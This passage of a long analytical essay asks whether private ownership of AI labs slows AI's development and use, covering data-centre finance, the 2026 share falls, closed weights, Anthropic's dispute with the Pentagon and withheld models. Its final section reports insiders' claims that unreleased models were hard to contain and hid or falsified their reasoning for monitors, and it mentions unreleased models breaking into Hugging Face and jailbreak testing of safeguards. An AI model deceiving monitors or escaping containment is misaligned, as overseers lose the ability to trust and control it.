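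In some deals the supplier also funds the customer, as AMD and Broadcom do for Anthropic. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, but the two companies together have paid out only the $4 billion it cost to make the chips. Such a deal can be sensible, as when a car maker lends to people who buy its cars. But if the lab fails to attract customers of its own, the chipmaker loses future sales and the value of its shares in the lab at the same time.

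Specialist data-centre companies, known as neoclouds, depend most on borrowing. The technology commentator Siegler notes that they may need to use Nvidia's chips as collateral for the loans that fund construction. By the time the builders install the chips, Nvidia may be selling better ones, and the collateral would have lost some of its value.

### Stagnation and the speed that might have been

Spending alone can't refute absolute stagnation, because a company can waste any amount of money, but what the money bought can. Timcke cites Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025, which found that the computing used to train notable models was doubling every five months, or growing about 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that capital expenditure at the four companies and Oracle grew 72 percent a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. Training computing therefore grew much faster than spending, presumably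 because chips improved and labs used more of them for their largest runs.

Recent results show that the productive forces in AI are still improving. OpenAI's Astra reached the top hacking level in the company's safety framework in 2026. In November, AI was used in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

Development fettering is harder to refute because testing it requires a comparison with development under other owners, which nobody can observe. Anyone judging the claim has to find something else to compare against.

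Earlier public projects are a fair guide to how much money a government might have provided. At the height of the Apollo programme, NASA's budget was less than 1 percent of US GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that AI construction will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the American canal, railway or electrification booms took. A peacetime government is very unlikely to have spent more. But we can't infer from Apollo whether a public laboratory would have used the money better, which is the other half of the Marxist claim.

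Universities are a poor substitute for a publicly owned lab in this comparison. Timcke reports that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable models in 2024, up from 60 percent a year earlier, but academics fell behind because they couldn't afford the chips. Their record shows what researchers achieve without capital, and a public owner might have had plenty of it. China has a more active state, but American chip controls make its results hard to compare.

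The fairest comparison may come from within the industry. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Both the publishing and the later secrecy happened under private ownership, so comparing them doesn't test capitalism against socialism. Still, the case shows that a discovery can speed up a whole field when its owner gives it away. It also shows why a company might stop sharing its discoveries, since publishing the transformer helped create Google's most dangerous competitor.

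### Duplicated work

Marxists who accept that AI is improving fast can reply that it improves wastefully. Several labs each buy their own chips, train similar models on similar text, and hide their methods from one another. A single public laboratory could do the work once and put the savings into a bigger model.

The five-month doubling time gives a rough estimate of the gain from pooling. If three labs each train a model of the same size, together they could train one with three times the computing. Computing triples in about eight months at that rate, so the pooled lab would reach each size of training run about eight months early. This gain is real but happens only once. Afterwards, the pooled lab would grow no faster than the separate ones unless its researchers also made discoveries faster.

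The estimate assumes that spending would stay the same without competition, and Google's record gives some reason to doubt that. If the three labs' total budget fell by half when they merged, their lead would shrink to about three months. If it fell by more than two-thirds, they would be behind.

It also counts only chips. Secrecy may waste more than duplicated training does, because a lab can spend months on an idea that a competitor has already found to be useless. Labs rarely publish their failures, so outsiders can't count these months. But when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's October assessment to avoid helping competitors, it admitted to having knowledge that would speed them up. That is direct evidence that private ownership of research slows at least one lab down. It doesn't show that sharing would have been safe, and in Gan's model the same secrecy helps drive the race.

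Duplication has some advantages too. Two labs working separately may try different methods, and if one is wrong the other can carry on. Secrets also leak, because researchers change jobs and competitors study each other's products. Timcke mentions that the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier in January 2025 with less advanced chips. So some of the eight months would probably disappear even if a pooled lab kept all its funding.

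The complaint that research is being neglected is stronger when critics can name the research. One example is the experiments for which OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't get chips, though it remains unclear whether profit was the reason. The boom makes the complaint harder to sustain for capabilities research, because researchers with an idea that promises a more powerful model have a good chance of finding money. Research that makes AI safer for people who aren't customers has fewer potential funders.

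### Capital with nowhere better to go

Timcke accepts that the technology is impressive and the investment unprecedented, but he sees the AI boom as a response to a crisis, not as a sign of health or the start of a new era of growth. He argues that capitalists have had more capital than they can profitably invest since manufacturing profits began to decline in the 1970s, and that this surplus went first into finance and property and is now going into AI. He follows the historian Giovanni Arrighi, who thought that a dominant economic power turns to finance in its "autumn", when its industries no longer offer enough profitable investments.

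Part of his case rests on Marx's theory that the rate of profit tends to fall. Marx held that only labour creates surplus value, the source of profit. If c is spending on machines and materials, v is wages and s is surplus value, the rate of profit is s/(c + v). A firm that spends 80 on machines and 20 on wages, and gets a surplus of 20, makes 20 percent. If competition forces it to spend 180 on machines while wages and surplus stay the same, its rate of profit falls to 10 percent. AI is an extreme case because the cost of training rose from about $5 million for GPT-3 to perhaps $100 million for GPT-4, while the labs employ relatively few people. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* extends the formula to wholly automated production, which would earn almost no profit.

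Most economists reject the labour theory of value behind this formula. Timcke says his figures fit the theory without proving it. He also claims that the labs may never earn enough to repay their investors, which anyone can check without taking a view on Marx.

OpenAI's accounts support Timcke so far. Its operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly twice its revenue. Anthropic's accounts fit his argument less well. He questions its valuation of $61 billion on revenue of $5 billion a year, but he reports in his introduction that its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion by the middle of 2026. That is the kind of growth he thought investors were unwise to expect. He also suggested that progress might be reaching a plateau, citing the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, but the models of 2026 have shown that it wasn't.

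His account of costs is inconsistent as well. He writes that a trained model can serve each extra user at almost no cost, but also that the cost of running models cancels out the labs' gains in revenue. Meta supports the second claim, having told investors that its AI service, Muse, is "very compute-intensive to run" and will need to become much cheaper before it is profitable. The inconsistency matters for his theory because a lab with huge fixed costs can become profitable by adding users only if each answer earns more than it costs to produce.

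Even if Timcke is right about everything else, he hasn't shown that ownership slows AI down. Investors looking for somewhere to put surplus capital would make AI develop faster than its likely profits could justify. His argument is a good answer to anyone who takes the boom as proof that capitalism is far from exhausted, but it counts against development fettering, at least until the money runs out.

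A crash could change that. When nineteenth-century railway investors lost their money, the tracks remained for others to use, but AI equipment ages much faster. Alphabet told investors that about 65 percent of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. Data centres and power lines would outlast a crash, but most of the chips would be old before a new owner put them to use.

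### The share falls of autumn 2026

Investors gave the theory a partial test that autumn. AI shares fell in October, and on 5 November they had one of their worst days in years. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4.4 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The chipmaker AMD lost about 14 percent during the day and Nvidia 8 percent (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Shares dropped again in early December.

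Seattle DJC's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks* (2026) describes months of worry that expensive borrowing would slow construction. But Oreskovic attributes the November fall in AI stocks mainly to the US midterm elections two days earlier, when voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would limit data centres. The analyst Dan Ives estimated that at least 10 percent of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the US would now never be built. A vote against a data centre may hold back the productive forces, but it isn't a relation of production in Marx's sense, and if anything it means the public is overruling the owners.

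Financing limits did hurt the weaker builders. The neocloud CoreWeave had about $50 billion of debt and a bond yielding around 15 percent in October, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Stocks Fall as Investors Reassess AI Expansion Timeline* (2026). If a company borrowed the full $41 billion for a one-gigawatt campus, it would pay about $2 billion a year in interest at 5 percent and $6 billion at 15 percent. A project that is viable at the lower rate can be unviable at the higher one, even with the same engineers, chips and demand.

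*美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (Jeong, 2026) summarised a Financial Times investigation that month. The investigation found that at least 47 large US data-centre projects had been delayed, withdrawn or refused approval during the year. Problems with power, permits and funding all contributed. SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord for the 10-gigawatt campus, was among the companies that postponed or shelved plans to go public. Anthropic might cancel a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale couldn't fund its West Virginia site or finish it on time.

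Nscale's site comes closest here to a named case of finance blocking useful capacity, but the project had not failed when Jeong wrote. Other delays had nothing to do with investors. At Stargate's Wisconsin site, the builders were still waiting for permission to construct the power connection, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026).

The richest companies barely slowed down. Between July and October, the four companies' combined guidance for 2026 moved from $720–745 billion to $720–740 billion. Only Microsoft cut its guidance, by $5 billion, and it blamed late deliveries by other companies. The four spent a record $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Two days before the November crash, *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reported that SpaceX, which owns xAI,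 had 3.6 gigawatts under construction. Even after the crash, Ives expected the industry to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, though he now thought growth would peak that year rather than in 2028 or 2029.

There is no sign yet that the falls slowed training. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and in September were over safety, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra twelve days after the November crash. But this is a weak test because data centres take years to plan and build. Google needed more than a year to speed up its construction after ChatGPT, and a slowdown could take as long to appear. Companies won't report their spending for the last quarter of 2026 until early 2027, and much of it will reflect orders they placed before the crash.

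### A race, a bubble or an ordinary investment

The same spending figure is compatible with very different motives. Suppose a company's accounts show $100 billion spent on data centres. If the company expects customers to pay it $130 billion after running costs, this is an ordinary investment, however large. If it expects only $60 billion from them but thinks a rival would otherwise destroy a business worth $70 billion, it is in a race. It accepts a $40 billion loss to avoid a $70 billion one, but would prefer that neither company built anything. If it expects $60 billion from customers but hopes to sell its shares to people who expect $150 billion, it is in a bubble.

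Paying customers are the best evidence that the spending is ordinary investment. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong cloud growth at both companies in October. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. But some of the largest cloud customers are AI labs, which get some of their money from investors, including the cloud companies themselves. To weigh this evidence, an outsider would need to know how much of the cloud revenue originally comes from people who use AI rather than from investors.

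Detecting a race requires looking at how companies respond to each other. Microsoft's spending jumped in 2023 and everyone else's followed in 2024, which fits a race. In late 2024, Microsoft slowed construction, abandoned gigawatts of leases and told investors that growth would slow, then reversed that guidance a quarter later. That also fits a race, but Microsoft was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI at the time, so competition may not explain the reversal. Meta is probably racing too, because it is spending as much as $145 billion in 2026 without a large cloud business to rent out the capacity.

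Even a race of this kind isn't necessarily reckless. Two companies that each build too many data centres waste their shareholders' money, but they endanger the public only if the cost leads them to cut safety work. The fixed bills described earlier create that risk by making a long pause more expensive.

A bubble should become apparent when credit tightens. If companies cancel projects while their data centres are full and customers are waiting, they were depending more on investors' optimism than on demand, but if they cancel because customers have stopped coming, they misjudged an ordinary investment. The price of renting older chips would help to distinguish these cases, since it should hold up as long as people want the computing. A company can also have several motives at once. Alphabet's $200 billion pays for data centres both to serve cloud customers who have already signed contracts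 and to protect Search from chatbots.

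## Do closed weights and restrictive licences hold back the use of AI?

Alphabet and its competitors are building data centres to sell AI to as many customers as they can, but the labs also limit who may use their models and for what. If private ownership fetters the use of AI, it is most likely to do so through these limits.

### What a lab can refuse

A lab's broadest restriction is to keep a model's weights closed. Customers then have to send their requests to computers the lab controls, so the lab can monitor the requests, raise its prices or cut customers off. Customers also can't keep using a model after the lab retires it.

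Labs also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published GPT-3's size and the main sources of its training data in 2020, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training method or data, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". OpenAI didn't say how much each reason mattered. Outsiders have had to rely on estimates, such as Epoch AI's figure of about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4.

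Price excludes people too. OpenAI launched GPT-4 at $30 per million tokens sent to the model and $60 per million tokens in its replies. That cost might have mattered to a charity offering free lessons, though a law firm would hardly have noticed it.

Labs commonly forbid customers from building rival models. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, prohibit developing competing models from its models' answers. This covers distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger model's answers.

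Meta offered its Llama models as an alternative, with conditions. Anyone could download the weights of Llama 2, released in July 2023, and run or modify them for free. But the licence forbade using Llama 2 or its answers to improve any other large language model. A company also needed Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out. This affected only a few large companies, because a start-up that passed the limit later would not need permission. In 2024 Meta let developers train other models on Llama 3.1's answers, provided they put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. In 2025 it withheld the rights to Llama 4 from companies based in the European Union.

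Meta then turned from its earlier strategy towards closed models, releasing Muse Spark in April 2026 without making its design or code public, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). It returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a home computer and has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Davison, *Meta launches open AI model*, 2026). A much larger model followed in October under a licence with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

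Competition seems to have loosened this restriction. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was urging the United States to lower its barriers to open models so they could compete better with Chinese ones.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended its ban on customers in places such as China to any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A Chinese retailer's subsidiary in Singapore can't use Claude even to answer complaints about late parcels. Anthropic said that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that they might distil its models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies". The first reason is about security, and the second is also about protecting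 Anthropic's business. However, an executive said the ban would affect Anthropic's revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), which adds that no US AI company had limited sales in this way before.

Finally, labs forbid certain purposes. Anthropic's ban on two military uses of Claude led to a long fight with the US government.

### Veblen's sabotage and Lenin's bottle machine

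The idea that owners profit by withholding is much older than AI. In *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), the American economist Thorstein Veblen took the word "sabotage" from radical trade unionists, who used it for tactics such as working slowly. He defined it as "a conscientious withdrawal of efficiency" and argued that businessmen practise it all the time. In his view, engineers in charge of a factory would make as much as its machines allowed, while its owners make only as much as they can sell at a profitable price, even if that leaves machines idle.

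Lenin made a related argument in *Imperialism, the Highest Stage of Capitalism* (1917). Once a few firms can fix prices, he wrote, they have less reason to improve their methods and may gain by holding improvements back. In his example, an American named Owens invented a machine that transformed bottle-making, and a German cartel of bottle manufacturers bought the patent and shelved it. Srnicek and Williams's complaint about patent wars belongs to the same tradition.

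Veblen's theory concerns use fettering, because the owners he describes restrict output they already know how to produce. It predicts that labs will charge well above cost and refuse customers who would pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. Lenin's bottle machine is an example of development fettering. Today's equivalent would be a lab buying a cheaper way to train or run models and suppressing it.

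There is no well-documented case of a frontier lab doing that, but secrecy would make one hard to find. Patents are public, so outsiders can see which inventions an owner isn't using, but a lab can shelve an unpublished method without outsiders knowing it exists. However, a competitor that discovers the same method independently can use it, which a patent would prevent.

Lenin also qualified his argument. He thought monopoly could never shut out competition in the world market completely or for very long, and that the profits from cheaper production would still tempt firms. Rapid progress at the labs is therefore a problem for his argument only if they are monopolists.

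### What falling prices show

A monopolist can make more money by charging a price that some customers won't pay. Suppose it costs a lab $20 a month to serve each subscriber, and 100 million people would subscribe if the service were free, with a million fewer for each dollar added to the price. At $20, 80 million people subscribe and the lab only covers its costs. At $60, 40 million subscribe and the lab makes $40 from each, for a maximum profit of $1.6 billion a month. The higher price excludes another 40 million people who would pay what it costs to serve them, which Veblen would call sabotage.

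If the lab's costs then fall to $10, its most profitable price falls to $55 and it gains 5 million subscribers, but half of the 90 million people who would pay $10 still go without. Falling prices and growing use therefore don't by themselves show that Veblen was wrong.

The size of the fall is better evidence of competition. In this example, even a lab with no costs would charge $50. Stanford's *AI Index* for 2025 reports that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. A lab would be unlikely to cut its price by more than 99 percent in two years, however much its costs fell, unless customers could go elsewhere.

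By then they could, and the alternatives kept getting better. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with open weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis of how R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, and a finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

These prices are for a fixed level of capability, which newer models soon surpass. The lab with the best model may still charge far more than the model costs to run until somebody catches up. Part of that margin pays for training, but a Marxist can fairly reply that a publicly funded lab wouldn't need it. Taxes could pay for training, and everyone willing to cover the running cost could use the model.

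Timcke argues in *The Enclosure of the Mind* that labs are selling tokens at a loss to make customers dependent, as railways and telephone networks once did, and will raise prices later. OpenAI's losses are consistent with this pricing. The later price rises are a forecast, and labs will find them hard to impose if customers can switch to other suppliers.

### How far behind are the free models?

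Most estimates put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its general capability index for early 2026, similar to the gap in quality between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The table adds Epoch AI's other measurements and those in *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks. It also includes the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for hacking, from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

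| Measure | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
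| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

The gap is wider on private benchmarks, probably because developers can train on the questions in public ones, deliberately or by accident. The private benchmarks may therefore be closer to the difference a customer would notice.

Closed weights therefore seem to delay people by months rather than exclude them for good. The delay used to matter more, because open models weren't much use for paid work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that hardly anyone did anything economically valuable with R1, but that two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

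Excluding China may even have helped produce these competitors. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products there spurred the growth of Chinese models. The Chinese government also blocks ChatGPT, so American companies are not solely responsible for that absence.

A free model still needs expensive equipment. To run Muse Spark Open at home, a user needs two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with a terabyte of memory between them. In an essay for Truthout, Tim Scott argues that open weights give the public access to a corporate product but no ownership, because a few companies still control the chips and data centres. His argument is a useful correction to the industry's talk of democracy. But a hospital that can choose its own model and rent computing from several companies is much less dependent than one that must buy both from OpenAI.

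The lag also measures only part of what is lost when weights are closed. It is the gap between closed models and the open ones that exist, not the ones developers could have built if OpenAI and Anthropic had shared everything. And it could grow if the Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, as Meta briefly did.

Keeping some models' weights closed may be worth the delay. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at about $1,000 per attack. A developer can't recall open weights once people have copied them, and users can strip out the safeguards. By the standard set earlier, withholding a model that is much better at producing such attacks is not fettering unless somebody can show that its release would be acceptably safe.

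In May 2026 Epoch AI still listed GPT-4 as available only through OpenAI's service. Danger can hardly explain why OpenAI keeps this older model closed, because in 2025 it published the weights of a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch AI's index compared with 126 for the original version of GPT-4. But few people lose much by this, because they can use the stronger model.

### More code, not much more software

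By Altman's count, ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, most of whom paid nothing. That growth makes a serious shortage of access unlikely. But use fettering concerns how much good the access does, and user growth is little evidence of that.

The best evidence on that comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

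The tools came in three generations. The first completed lines of code, the second edited code alongside the developer, and the third worked alone on whole tasks. Developers who adopted all three made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases.

Demirer and his colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because somebody still has to review the changes and prepare the release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose the two count equally, with X as the amount of code from AI and H as human effort, both starting at 1. Output is then

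((X⁻³ + H⁻³)/2)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code without adding any human effort raises output by 21 percent. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent.

The developers in this study already had the models, so closed weights and licence terms can't explain why so little of the extra code became finished software. If a public lab gave everyone the same tools for free, the same queue of code would still be waiting for review. A Marxist could answer that employers decide how many reviewers to hire. That is true, but it is a complaint about the ownership of software companies, and it would apply even if every model were free.

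Ownership may matter more at the last stage. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in their total use in the first three months after launch. The apps might be poor, or people might not have found them, but the data don't show which. Apple and Google own three of the four marketplaces and strongly influence what customers see. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where AI may have done more good.

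### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic allowed them to use it for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military was using the model.

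In autumn 2025 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies. But he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models would weaken his objection about reliability but strengthen the one about surveillance.

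Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

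Two courts then reached different conclusions under different laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, though the military was free to choose another supplier. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can be a risk if it shapes a product to deny some of its functions, however noble its motives. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant to stop saboteurs, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects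 it to agree.

Neither Veblen nor Lenin would have predicted this kind of withholding. Anthropic had a military agreement worth up to $200 million, and told the appeals court it might lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Withholding may have won the company some goodwill from staff and customers, but it seems a risky way to maximise profit.

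The ban on lethal autonomous warfare looks like a safeguard, because the company that trained and tested Claude says the model isn't safe for that use. Surveillance is a harder case, because Claude might do it well. Benchmarks can't settle whether the ban held back a valuable use or prevented an abuse, because that depends on what one thinks a government should know about its citizens.

### Who would set the limits instead?

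The government's supporters object less to the limits than to who set them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". A lawyer for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, much as a socialist might, that a supplier can't expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations" and that "profit-seeking corporations" should not define the terms of war.

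Yet if the federal government had owned Claude, Hegseth and the other officials who wanted the limits removed could have removed them without a contract dispute, and only Congress or the courts could have stopped them. Some lawmakers want Congress to write rules for military AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Such rules would have a legitimacy that Anthropic's policy lacks, since nobody elected Amodei. Until they exist, "all lawful uses" includes anything legislators have not yet forbidden. Lenin would not have trusted this kind of public ownership either, because he regarded the state under capitalism as an instrument of the ruling class.

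A lab that belonged to its workers might have kept the limits. Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it. But they may not speak for most of their colleagues, and AI researchers are no more accountable to the public than shareholders are. Open weights would have left the decision to whoever downloaded the model. A licence could still forbid surveillance, but the developer would find it very hard to tell whether an army was obeying it.

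Private ownership also protects people less than Anthropic's refusal might suggest. Google, OpenAI and xAI had military contracts as large as Anthropic's, and a government that can choose among four suppliers needs only one to agree. If there were a single public lab, its decision would apply to everyone, so a great deal would depend on who ran it.

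## When labs withhold their strongest models, is the reason danger, profit or scarce computing power?

OpenAI first withheld a language model in February 2019, when it published only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

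The models that labs withheld in 2026 were far more dangerous and far more valuable, so a lab could have had several reasons for withholding one. It might fear what customers would do with the model, want to keep its lead over rivals, lack the chips to serve everyone, or be following a government's request.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers saw signs during training that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would be unusually capable. They spent 24 hours checking its behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which Anthropic says it had never done before. Staff got access on 24 February, the same day the company withdrew its promise to pause. In tests, the model found flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers didn't know about, and wrote working attacks that exploited them without human help.

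Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, named after the scheme, lists prices of $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens in its replies, but the company also promised up to $100 million of free use.

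Anthropic's safety framework did not require the restriction, as the company states in a footnote to the model's system card. In the card, Anthropic assesses catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concludes that they remain low. Those risks do not include criminals using the model to break into computers. Anthropic therefore did more than it had promised, but it had no published rule for when the restriction should end.

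Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 companies, and the White House objected. Officials worried about security and thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports. On 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government and others, Anthropic announced it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

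A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general release and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners only. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 would help with hacking. In Fable 5, classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to distil the model. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said these safeguards were "robust enough for a general release". Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a range of harmful behaviour, without finding one, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

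Anthropic attributed the public release, nine weeks after the announcement, to better safeguards. The timing makes that account a little hard to accept. Only seven days before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed the safeguards a general release would need. Fortune (2026) points out that the company had also filed confidentially to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch. Anthropic later said that it had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready when it wrote that they didn't exist. But it also admitted making them too broad so that it could release the model sooner.

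Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

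Part of the April restriction has never ended. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only organisations the company has vetted can use the latest version, although security teams and life scientists can now apply for access.

### Two restricted releases at OpenAI

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners. The US government had approved each partner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). TechSpot relays a report that the administration wanted its intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model.

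OpenAI complied with the government's request but objected to it. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks. In the company's own tests, Sol had not reached the critical level of hacking ability, so the government was asking for more caution than OpenAI's safety framework required.

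GPT-6 Astra did reach that level. When OpenAI released it in September, it limited the most advanced hacking help to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI said it would widen access once it was confident the model could help defenders without helping attackers too much.

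OpenAI restricted the rest of Astra's abilities only briefly. Selected organisations got the model on 3 September, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Some customers still found this too slow, and Altman apologised to them.

### Models that stayed inside

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published mathematics from models that nobody outside the labs could use. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Neither model had been released by early December.

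The best account of why labs withhold such models is Mills (2026), *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios investigation published on 24 November. More than two dozen sources told Mills about debates within Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the stronger models. According to these sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

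These sources were anonymous, and alarmed employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But two dozen is a lot of sources for such closely guarded matters, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer were also unreleased. Some sources with direct knowledge also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If they are right, the labs are withholding these models only temporarily.

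OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

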